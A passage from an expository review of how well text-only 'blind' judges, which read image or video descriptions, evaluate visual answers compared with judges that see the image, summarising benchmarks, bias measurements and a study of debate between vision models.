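| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Video | 0.79 | 0.70 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Video | 0.81 | 0.77 | 71% |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that giving the judge the video is crucial. The large sighted judges beat every text judge in the table, and one of them is the model that wrote the descriptions, so something was lost between its view of the video and the text judges' verdicts. But no text judge had more than 14 billion parameters, and at similar sizes the results are mixed. The sighted Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly ahead of the text judge Qwen3-8B on the first two benchmarks but seven points behind it on LongVideoBench, where Qwen3-8B used descriptions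 from a model ten times larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The first two benchmarks also favour text judges, because their "correct" ratings depend on what a written description can convey. One model wrote progressively worse versions of a good answer and another rated them, and the prompts for both steps included a written description of the video. VATEX, a benchmark of video captions, avoids this problem by using ratings from people. On VATEX, four of the five Qwen3 judges had a typical error (root mean square) of more than two points, compared with 1.4 for the largest sighted judge. The sighted judges Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did as badly as those text judges, with errors of about 2.3 and 2.4 points, but three other sighted judges, LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Video-R1-7B, had errors between 1.5 and 1.9.

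Longer reasoning did not close the gap. Waheed and colleagues turned on Qwen3's "thinking mode", which reasons at length before giving a rating, for the three smallest text judges. On LongVideoBench, the 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 58 to 62 percent and the 1.7-billion one from 64 to 65, while the 4-billion one fell from 67 to 65. On VideoJudgeVCG, the correlation fell for all three. This is roughly what one would expect when the description stays the same. Reasoning can improve how the judge reads stated facts ($a$) and perhaps how it guesses ($g$), but it cannot recover an event that the describer left out.

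*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already tested models as judges without the image, first with no description and then with a detailed one. For GPT-4V, the description raised the correlation with human scores from 0.299 to 0.435. The paper presents the GPT-4V result as evidence that language models in general can judge well from a good description, but the correlation fell for the text-only models, from 0.126 to 0.060 for LLaMA-2-70B, from 0.151 to 0.054 for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0.223 to 0.154 for GPT-3.5. These models were weak readers by current standards, and a long description may have distracted them from the answers. Their results are mainly a reminder that adding a description can hurt a judge with a low $a$.

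Excluding ties, GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8 percent of pairwise comparisons without a description of the image and 87.8 percent with one. It did almost as well when it had to guess without the description, so these comparisons cannot show whether the description was good.

### False text next to the image

False text can mislead a model even when the model has the image. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* tested six models on questions about 499 deliberately odd pictures, such as one of ice cream in a microwave. The test added a false sentence describing the ordinary version of each scene, and the prompt told the model to follow the image if the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3 percent with only the image and the question, and 7.9 percent with the false sentence added. It adopted the false claim in 92 percent of cases.

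Having GPT-5.1 describe the image first barely helped. A second call, which answered from that description, the question and the false sentence, reached only 11.8 percent.

A different two-call arrangement reached 84.2 percent. The first call, the "witness", received the image and the question without the false sentence. The second call acted as a blind judge. It received the witness's report and the false sentence, but not the image, with instructions to prefer a confident report when the two conflicted. It did far better than the same model given the image and the false sentence together. But the sentence was always false in this condition, so the instructions favoured the right source and removed most of the difficulty of judging blind, which is knowing which account to trust.

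The fall to 7.9 percent should not be taken as typical. Many of the questions ask what is usual. One is "What food is usually heated in a microwave?", and the expected answer is ice cream because the picture shows it. A model that answers "leftovers" has arguably answered the question as written, which may be why adding the *false* sentence raised the scores of the other five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6 to 52.3 percent, possibly because the prompt with the sentence also included an instruction to prioritise the image, which made clear what kind of answer was wanted. The source of the text also mattered, as GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent with the false sentence when GPT-4o regenerated the text for 100 of the odd pictures.

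A comparison within the two-call arrangement is more convincing because it changes only what the witness reads. When the witness also saw the false sentence, GPT-5.1's final accuracy dropped from 84.2 to 63.7 percent. Four other models lost between 3.5 and 8.2 points, and Kimi-K2.5 gained about 5. Most of these models therefore did better when the witness did not see the false text. It is presumably also better to hide a candidate answer from the describer, which may otherwise copy a mistake from the answer that it would not have made on its own.

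Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tested hiding the claim from the describer, using 40 claims about one animated film. When a 2-billion-parameter vision model was given both a frame and a claim, it approved all 40 claims, including one about a blue car, though the film has no car. Kumar then had the model caption the frame without the claim, and gave the caption and the claim to a separate text judge.

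The outcome then depended on the choice of text judge. A 3-billion-parameter chat model rejected all 40 claims under a strict prompt and accepted all 40 under a softer one. A much smaller model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rejected 11 of the 14 claims drafted for questions with a false premise and none of the 19 drafted for ordinary questions. In 7 of those 11 rejections, the caption neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Rejecting unsupported claims works well when the claims are invented, but it would also reject true claims about small details that the caption left out.

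The clean result on the ordinary questions is weaker than it looks, because the same vision model wrote both the captions used to draft the claims and the new captions used to check them. If it mistook one animal for another both times, the new caption would support the mistaken claim.

### Planting errors on purpose

The formula suggests a simple experiment, which is to change only the disputed fact in a correct description and count how often a blind judge changes its verdict. No published study appears to have done this with descriptions of images, so there is no good measurement of how closely blind judges follow a misreport.

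The nearest test concerns tool calls, the requests that a language model sends to other software. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), text judges decided whether the values in such requests were right, using a reference that derived each value from the conversation history. The researchers then replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two of three benchmarks, the four judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. Among wrong values that a judge had rejected without the reference, acceptance rose by 11 to 51 points.

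The wrong values on those two benchmarks were mistakes that models had actually made. The judges behaved differently on the third benchmark, where the researchers had generated the wrong values by rule. Without a reference, the judges had accepted at most about 11 percent of these values, which suggests that the errors were easier to recognise. A describer's mistakes are likely to be more like those on the first two benchmarks, since they also come from a model and usually sound reasonable.

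Judges do not always follow false text. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and found that judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference. The paper attributes this to the judges' own knowledge overriding the text, particularly when the replacement was absurd, as when the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper named someone who had never played football.

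This resistance would protect a blind judge against an implausible misreport. It would not help when the describer says the five-legged puma has four legs, because that false description agrees with general knowledge. It could even do harm if the describer correctly counted five legs and the judge refused to believe it.

Wrong captions have a less predictable effect on models that can see the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that when such models answered correctly despite a misleading caption, they had mostly ignored it. In other cases, they accepted the caption completely and reasoned about a scene that was not in the image. A blind judge has no image to use instead of the caption.

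An experiment on audio removed errors instead of adding them. The system in *Bagpiper* (2026) writes a detailed caption of a recording and then answers questions from it. Correcting the speech transcriptions in the captions raised accuracy on 333 questions from 72.4 to 73.0 percent, a difference of two questions. The corrections came from another speech recogniser and covered only the spoken words, so other mistakes in the captions remained. Still, most of the transcription errors evidently did not affect the answers. An experiment that added random errors to image descriptions could likewise find almost no effect, even if every error about a disputed fact misled the judges.

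The long image captions with planted errors in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) would suit the missing experiment. One language model altered visual facts in a correct caption, and another, which could not see the image, searched the result for anything inconsistent or implausible. The researchers kept only the errors it missed. A blind judge would be unlikely to spot these errors from the text. The experiment could pair each one with a question about the altered fact and an answer that makes the same mistake, then directly measure how often the judge accepts the answer.

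## What judges decide from the wording alone

When a description leaves out the disputed fact, the judge can often still guess correctly from the question and the answers. In the accuracy formula, $g$ is the chance that such a guess is right. Where $g$ is high, a blind judge scores well even if its descriptions are poor, so its accuracy poorly predicts how it would do on questions that can't be answered without the image.

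### Where good guesses come from

A model can answer some visual questions from general knowledge, without seeing the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual size of refrigerators. On MMMU, a benchmark that requires extensive subject knowledge, GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images.

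Other guesses exploit patterns in how a benchmark was built. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that include one. To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on most of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest. Training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench but did not raise it on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success there probably comes from knowledge.

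A blind judge can also infer some of what an image shows from the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that people usually ask about something they can see. A judge who reads "Is the blue umbrella under the black umbrella?" can infer that the photograph almost certainly contains a blue umbrella and a black one.

These clues alone can be enough to score well on visual benchmarks. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the images. That ratio includes lucky guesses, since a model with 80 percent accuracy on four-option questions would keep 31 percent of it by choosing at random. They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without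 the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat leading models that had the X-rays and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, which luck cannot explain. CaptionQA's makers screened their questions to remove those that models could answer without the image.

The wording of the prompt matters too. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was there. When the prompt implied an image, models often described an imaginary one and answered from that. A blind judge's measured performance may therefore depend on whether it is told that the image is missing.

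A judge can also get clues from the candidate answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets that pair a better answer about an image with a worse one. On new pairs from the same datasets, the models picked the better answer 87.1, 100 and 87.0 percent of the time. Reward models trained and tested without images scored 85.4, 99.5 and 85.5 percent.

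The 99.5 percent figure was for POVID, where the worse answers were made by inserting hallucinations into good ones. The insertions often added description that the question had not asked for, and a model could learn to reject answers with this extra description without knowing what was in the picture. The text-only models stayed almost as accurate on test sets balanced for length, so length explained little of their accuracy.

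What the models had learned carried over poorly to other data. The reward models with images averaged 91.4 percent on their own datasets and 68.1 percent on each other's, and the one trained on POVID scored 47.8 percent on one of the others, slightly below chance. Any experiment that plants errors in answers or descriptions can have the same problem, because judges can catch the errors by their style. The screening of DetailVerifyBench's planted errors guards against this.

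### Judges that have the image and hardly use it

A judge can rely on wording even when the image is in front of it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou and colleagues measured this by running the same judges on the same pairs of answers with and without the image. Their Image Reliance Score (IRS) is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without it},$$

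where a verdict counts as accurate if it matches the answer that people preferred. They used two benchmarks. The pairwise part of MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 comparisons, and VL-RewardBench has 1,247, which its makers chose because several smaller models had made errors on them. Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the human labels and corrected those they identified before testing. The table gives each judge's accuracy with the image, in percent, and its IRS, in points. A negative IRS means that the judge did better without the image.

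| Judge | Accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge | IRS | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 2.8 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | −1.0 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | −0.1 | 56.0 | 1.9 |

Seeing the image adds less than 3 points to any judge's score on the first benchmark and less than 5 on the second, and two judges do slightly better without it. None of these judges is current, and the best are only about 17 points better than a coin toss on the first benchmark.

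Zou and colleagues trace the problem to informativeness bias, which can mislead a judge even when the judge can see the error. In one of their examples, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image does not show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, but when the same model has to answer the question itself, it answers that no sign shows the name.

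To measure the bias, they first had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, going by helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. GPT-4o did not get the image and had instructions to ignore correctness. People who did the same task agreed with it on 91 and 94 percent of pairs in samples of 100 from each benchmark. Zou and colleagues then split the pairs into two groups. In the first, people had preferred the more informative answer, so detail is a helpful clue. In the second, people had preferred the less informative one, so detail is misleading. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the groups:

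$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{helpful}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}.$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o is right on 85.3 percent of the pairs where detail helps and 26.3 percent of those where it misleads. This difference, which measures bias, is 59 points for GPT-4o, 52.9 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The benchmark hides most of this, because detail is misleading in only 32 percent of its pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is

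$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4.$$

A rule that always picked the more informative answer, without judging whether it was true, would score 68 percent. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with the standard prompt scored that high, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.6 percent. When they resampled the benchmark so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55 percent, compared with the 50 percent the rule would score.

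The measure assumes that people who preferred the less informative answer did so because the other one was wrong. Some may have preferred it because it was shorter, and a judge that chose the longer answer may have interpreted the image correctly but differed in its preference for length. The 59 points may therefore overstate the problem, though the park example and others like it show that at least some of the bias is a preference for false detail.

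Length explains part of the bias, since informative answers tend to be longer. To control for length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept the pairs that then differed by no more than five words. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The padding may have made the less informative answers worse to read, so some of the remaining bias could come from judges reasonably penalizing the padding.

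Removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. The image helped more on the pairs where detail misleads than on the others, so these judges do use it somewhat. A blind judge with an uninformative description has nothing to correct its bias, which is why its $g$ can fall below one half. A debate judge would have the same weakness if its scoring rules rewarded detailed arguments.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

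Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge check the facts before it compares the answers. The judge first rewrites each answer to fit the image. If an answer mentions a Boeing 747 but the image shows only that the plane is large, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image does not confirm the model. The judge then merges the rewritten answers into a single text, the anchor, and compares the original answers with it.

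This raised accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o rose from 66.5 to 75.8 percent, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 65.3 to 75.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.6 to 73.4. Weaker models gained less, presumably because they make worse corrections. In a timing test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, judging took about twice as long. The bias shrank but did not disappear, as GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs where detail misleads rose from 26.3 to 45.3 percent, still worse than guessing.

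Two simpler remedies that failed are more instructive for blind judging. In one, the judge wrote a general caption of the image and then used both the caption and the image, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.8 percent. In the park example, the caption did not mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name.

In the other, the judge answered the question itself and used its own answer as a reference. GPT-4o improved from 26.3 to 31.8 percent on the pairs where detail misleads, but dropped from 85.3 to 80.7 percent on the others because it rejected true details that were missing from its own answer. BIRCH avoids both errors because the anchor covers every detail in either of the answers being compared, so the judge does not have to decide whether a missing detail is false.

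A describer for a blind judge could do the same and report on each thing the answers mention. But it would then have to read the answers, and it might copy their mistakes. That happened with BIRCH on a question whose correct answer was 5,200 million. One candidate gave 5.2 million, and the judge copied the wrong figure into the anchor. Telling the describer only the topic, as suggested earlier for the umbrellas, would avoid this.

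### Seventy-nine questions where the image mattered

In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study centroid erasure, which blurs a model's internal representation of text by replacing each token's representation with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. They run a vision-language model twice, once normally and once with the text blurred, and push the final answer away from answers that scored highly in the blurred run. On some questions this turns a wrong answer into a right one.

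They collected 79 such corrections on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BLINK and MMBench, and had two outside models answer the questions with and without the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the corrected answer on 93.7 percent of the questions with the image and 48.1 percent without it. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on 81.0 percent with the image and 44.3 percent without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of almost 46 points is more than ten times the largest IRS that Zou and colleagues found.

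Paruchuri and colleagues offer this result as support for the corrections being plausible and do not treat it as a measure of how much the image contributes. They used the known correct answers to select the 79 questions, and the runs with and without the image also had different settings for how long the model could think and write.

The selection of questions explains much of the contrast with Zou and colleagues. A vision-language model first got all 79 questions wrong, then got them right after an adjustment meant to reduce its reliance on text. This excludes questions a model gets right at once from general knowledge, and favours those where the text suggests a wrong answer and the image corrects it. The task also differs. The two Gemini models chose a letter from a list, so no long, confident answer could sway them, whereas Zou and colleagues' judges compared two pieces of prose. The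 Gemini models are also newer.

The choice of questions can change the gap between the same model's accuracy with and without the image or video. Brown and colleagues removed 54 percent of VSI-Bench, mainly questions that a model could guess from answer statistics. For one video model they had trained on similar questions, accuracy fell from 57.1 to 48.7 percent with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 percent without it. The gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The gap varies much more between subjects, from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*.

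The 3-point and 46-point figures each depend on how many of the questions someone could settle from the text, so neither can be taken as the value of seeing the image.

### Changing the image to see whether the verdict follows

Because the IRS is a difference between two accuracies, it can also miss the image's influence entirely. If the image corrects 20 of 100 verdicts and makes 20 others wrong, the IRS is zero even though 40 verdicts changed.

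Taking the image away is also a doubtful test because a judge's verdicts can depend much more on whether there is an image than on what it shows. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77 percent of cases when the image was blanked, but in only 57 percent when it was replaced with one from a different question. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90 and 33 percent.

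In their own test, the researchers edit the image so that the right verdict changes. They first take a written solution to a question about an image and plant one false visual claim in it, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue. The judge should reject this solution. They then recolour the chart so that the tallest bar is blue, leave the text unchanged, and ask the judge again. A judge that uses the image should now accept the solution.

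Some judges change their verdicts at the slightest disturbance, so Khanbayov and Kurban also show each judge a re-encoded copy of the original image with the same content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates of change:

$$\text{VGS} = \Pr[\text{verdict changes after the edit}] - \Pr[\text{verdict changes after re-encoding}].$$

A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right and one that is always wrong both score 1, because their verdicts change with every edit. The score therefore measures whether a judge uses the image, but not whether it judges correctly.

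A judge that uses the image may still get a low score, because its verdict can follow an edit only if it detects the edit. Models often miss changes that conflict with how a subject usually looks, as with the five-legged puma. A judge that misses these changes might still read unedited images well enough to be useful.

To tell these cases apart, Khanbayov and Kurban add a second measurement, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR). The judge scores the correct solution and the one with the planted error against the same image, and the GEDR is the share of cases in which it scores the correct one higher. If nothing in the text reveals the error, a judge that ignores the image can have a GEDR of at most one half, and less if it often gives both solutions the same score. A rate above one half therefore shows that the judge is using the image, even if its VGS is zero.

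Together the two scores give an estimate of how many edits the judge missed. Let $\pi_1$ be the chance that it reads the disputed detail correctly in the original image, $\pi_2$ the chance that it does so in the edited one, and $\Delta$ the rate at which re-encoding changes its verdict. Suppose the judge simply compares what it reads with what the text claims. It then prefers the correct solution exactly when it has read the original correctly, so $\text{GEDR} = \pi_1$. Its verdict on the false claim changes exactly when it reads the edited image correctly, provided it had not already misread the original as showing the planted value, so $\text{VGS} = \pi_2 - \Delta$. Subtracting gives

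$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = \text{GEDR} - \text{VGS} - \Delta.$$

For the open model InternVL3-8B on questions about charts, the GEDR is 0.66, the VGS is 0.29 and $\Delta$ is zero. By this estimate, the model reads the disputed value correctly in 66 percent of the original charts but only 29 percent of the edited ones. An auditor who had only the VGS would rate the model much lower.

The table shows the results for nine judges, averaged over four datasets. "Edits missed" is the estimate of $\pi_1 - \pi_2$.

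| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

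Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Khanbayov and Kurban tested in August 2026, is the only recent frontier model here and has the highest score on both measures. VisualPRM, which came second, is a small model trained to check reasoning about images. The averages give equal weight to two datasets with about 100 cases each and two with only 16 and 22, so small differences mean little. On the charts alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash has a VGS of 0.61 and a GEDR of 0.72. Khanbayov and Kurban separately tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer small model, which did poorly on the same charts, with a VGS of 0.04 and a GEDR of 0.21.

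Of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, six have a VGS below 0.20 and a GEDR above 0.5. An auditor who rejected every judge with a VGS below 0.20 for ignoring the image would have been wrong about these six. The most extreme combination is Llama-3.2-Vision on questions about state capitals, where it preferred the correct solution in all 22 cases and never changed its verdict after an edit.

The result in that example reflects the scoring method as much as what Llama noticed. Llama gave scores out of ten, which Khanbayov and Kurban converted into accept or reject. The edit lowered its average score from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off, so most verdicts stayed the same. When the researchers asked judges to read out the disputed detail directly, the result for Llama on this dataset was 0.86 away from its GEDR, though the two should be equal. The estimate of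 missed edits is therefore unreliable in this case, and "missed" can include edits that a judge noticed but that did not move its score far enough to change the verdict. The researchers also varied how far they changed the bars in a chart, and three of four judges were no more likely to follow the larger changes.

The same dataset shows how hard it is to keep clues out of the text. Each question showed a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asked for its capital. In the first version, the planted error was something like "the highlighted state is Wyoming, its capital is Denver", which a judge can reject from geography alone. Text-only judges caught nearly every error. Khanbayov and Kurban removed the state's name from the solution, but it was still in the question. After they removed it there too, the judges still caught nearly every error, because the false capital was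 almost never among the question's four options. Restricting the false capitals to those options left only 22 of the 48 cases, and detection without the image fell to between 36 and 64 percent.

Neither score predicted how judges choose among several solutions. On the charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has one of the lowest VGS averages, picked a visually wrong solution least often, in 11 percent of cases, and Llama-3.2-Vision did so most often, in 71 percent. The two scores help diagnose why a judge fails, but how often it accepts wrong answers has to be measured separately.

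### The same test for a judge that reads a description

Khanbayov and Kurban tested judges that receive the image. The following extension of their test to a blind judge is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

Suppose an answer about the canal photograph puts the blue umbrella under the black one. A describer writes a description without seeing the answer, and the blind judge gives a verdict. Someone then edits the photograph so that the umbrellas swap places, and the same describer writes a new description, which the judge receives with the same question and answer. The correct verdict has changed, so the judge's verdict should change too.

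Failures are easier to locate with a blind judge than with a sighted one, because anyone can read the description the judge receives after the image is edited. If the new description gives the umbrellas the same positions as before, or never mentions them, the describer has failed and the judge could not have detected the change. If the description reports the new positions and the verdict stays the same, the judge has relied on something else, such as general knowledge or the style of the answer. If the verdict changes but the statement about the umbrellas does not, the judge is reacting to incidental wording.

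Let $f$ be the share of edits that the new description reports correctly, and $v$ the share of those for which the verdict changes as it should. The whole system then responds correctly to a share $fv$ of edits. With invented values of $f = 0.6$ and $v = 0.9$, that is 54 percent. Someone who looked only at the verdicts might replace the judge, even though a better describer would help far more.

The re-encoding control needs more care here because a describer often words things differently each time it runs, even for the same image. The experimenter should therefore have it describe the unedited photograph several times and count how often the verdict changes. The second measurement carries over easily. The experimenter keeps the description fixed, gives the judge a right answer and one with a planted error, and compares its success rate with its success rate when the description is blank.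 The difference shows how much the description contributes beyond the wording of the answers.

Models' answers to questions about edited images suggest that $f$ could be very low. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed a small Qwen model pairs of pictures that differed only in an edited count, such as the number of legs on an animal. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures, and for 131 of those it gave the same number after the edit. If its descriptions were no better than its answers, at most 5 percent of these edits would reach the judge. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing the background raised models' accuracy at counting in such altered images by 21 points, so giving the describer a close crop of the disputed object may help.

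Sending the describer no image at all is also a useful test. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, leading models given no image confidently described one anyway more than 60 percent of the time on average. If an upload fails, a blind judge could receive a fluent description of a made-up image and would have no way to notice.

### Two reasons for a small gap

Researchers sometimes find that a blind judge does almost as well as a sighted one, and it is tempting to conclude that the description was good enough. There are two other explanations. Suppose that both judges get a share $w$ of the questions right from the wording alone. On the remaining questions, the sighted judge is right with probability $s$ and the blind judge with probability $b$. The gap between their accuracies is

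$$(1-w)(s-b).$$

The gap is small when $w$ is close to 1, because the benchmark's text gives away its answers, or when $s$ is close to $b$, because the sighted judge gains little from the image. For example, with $b = 0.5$, the gap is 4 points both when $w = 0.9$ and $s = 0.9$ and when $w = 0.2$ and $s = 0.55$.

The sighted judge's accuracy helps to tell these cases apart. It is 99 percent in the leaky case and 64 percent in the weak one. The reward models that Li and colleagues trained on POVID scored 100 percent with images and 99.5 percent without, so they clearly belong to the leaky kind. GPT-4o's scores of 66 and 65 percent on MLLM-as-a-Judge look more like those of a weak judge, though that benchmark also leaks, since a preference for detail scores 68 percent on it. A weak judge remains a possible explanation even with stronger models. *MJ1* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro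 reach only 70 to 76 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a harder set of comparisons.

The gap should close because a good description raises $b$ towards a high $s$. To show that the description is responsible, an experiment needs a third judge that reads only the question and the answers. If that judge does nearly as well as the other two, the benchmark cannot show whether the description was any good.

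## Two sighted models arguing before a blind judge

The umbrella question comes from Adhikari and Lapata's study, the most direct test of a blind judge that weighs competing accounts of an image. On the questions put to debate, the judge was right more often than any of the debaters. It is far less clear how much the debates contributed to this.

### How a debate runs

The four debaters are open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The questions come from three benchmarks. MME has 2,374 yes/no questions on perception and simple reasoning. The rest are multiple-choice, with 847 from MMMU, which requires college-level knowledge, and 540 from MathVista, which covers mathematics in figures and charts.

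Each model first answers every question alone. For each of the six possible pairs of models, the disagreement set is the questions on which their answers differ. The pairs disagree on 26 to 34 percent of MME, 40 to 60 percent of MathVista and 54 to 63 percent of MMMU, which gives about 8,700 debates in all. Each model defends the answer it gave, whereas many earlier experiments assigned each debater a side.

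In round one, each debater lists what it can see in the image that bears on the question, such as the position, colour and size of the objects, and builds an argument from it. In round two, each reads its opponent's argument, picks out the points of disagreement and responds to them. The debates stop after two rounds because the models can process only a limited amount of text.

The judge then lists the premises (the observations each argument rests on) and scores each premise from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. Relevance is whether the premise bears on the answer. Acceptability is whether common sense supports it and whether it fits the same debater's other premises. Credibility depends on how much detail it gives. The judge keeps only premises that score 3 on all three criteria, checks each against the description given by the debater who made it, and rules. On multiple-choice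 questions, the judge may choose an answer that neither debater gave.

For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata ran two rounds of consultancy on the same questions.

### What the judge got right

The table gives accuracy on the disagreement sets, in percent. The first column of figures is the model's own accuracy, and the other two are the judge's.

| Model | Before debate | After debate | After consultancy |
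|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 |

The figures after debate hardly vary because every debate counts towards two rows. They amount to a single result, that the judge was right about 59 percent of the time. Molmo-O's rise of almost 29 points is therefore mostly due to how often it was wrong before debate.

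Picking a debater at random would score about 42 percent, the average of the first column. That is below half because both debaters can be wrong on multiple-choice questions. Two different answers cannot both be right, so one debater was right in roughly 84 percent of debates, double the random score. The judge did far better than chance but fell well short of the 84 percent that a perfect judge would score.

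Always siding with Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, is a tougher baseline for the judge. In debates that included Qwen, this rule was right 55.0 percent of the time and the judge 60.5 percent. Consultancy reached 59.9 percent on the same questions. Over about 4,200 debates, the 0.6-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be chance, so an opponent added little or nothing to the judge's accuracy on these questions. Debate's large advantage over consultancy came with the weaker models, whose opponents often had a better answer.

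### When one debater is much stronger

In lopsided pairings the judge could make things worse. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy fell in both protocols when the models' abilities were far apart, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. Their published figures show why this pairing is hard to improve on. On a yes/no question exactly one debater is right. If the two models have accuracies $a_1 > a_2$ on the whole benchmark and disagree on a share $\delta$ of it, the stronger model is right in a share

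$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2\delta}$$

of the debates. Qwen scores 82.9 percent on MME and Molmo-O 70.1, and they disagree on 670 of the 2,374 questions, or 28.2 percent. Qwen is therefore right in 73 percent of their debates, and a judge that is right less often than that does harm. Between LLaVA-OneVision (74.6) and Molmo-D (73.2), the bar is only 52 percent.

Always backing the model with the higher overall score would be right in nearly 62 percent of debates across all six MME pairings, slightly above the judge's average for the three benchmarks together. Using this rule requires some labelled questions to find out which model is stronger, and the judge had no such information. But a supervisor who can label even a few hundred questions should try the rule before running debates.

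The judge helped most on MMMU, where none of the debaters reached 47 percent on the full benchmark. Adhikari and Lapata take this as evidence that debate is valuable on reasoning tasks. Another explanation is that the judge knew more of the answers. In Brown and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did better on MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images than any of these debaters did with them. One sample MMMU question in the debate paper is how many molecules of saccharin someone could make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. Anyone who knows that the formula is C₇H₅NO₃S can work out without the picture that the oxygen runs out after four molecules. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model could well do this without help from two 7-billion-parameter debaters.

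### Winning and being right

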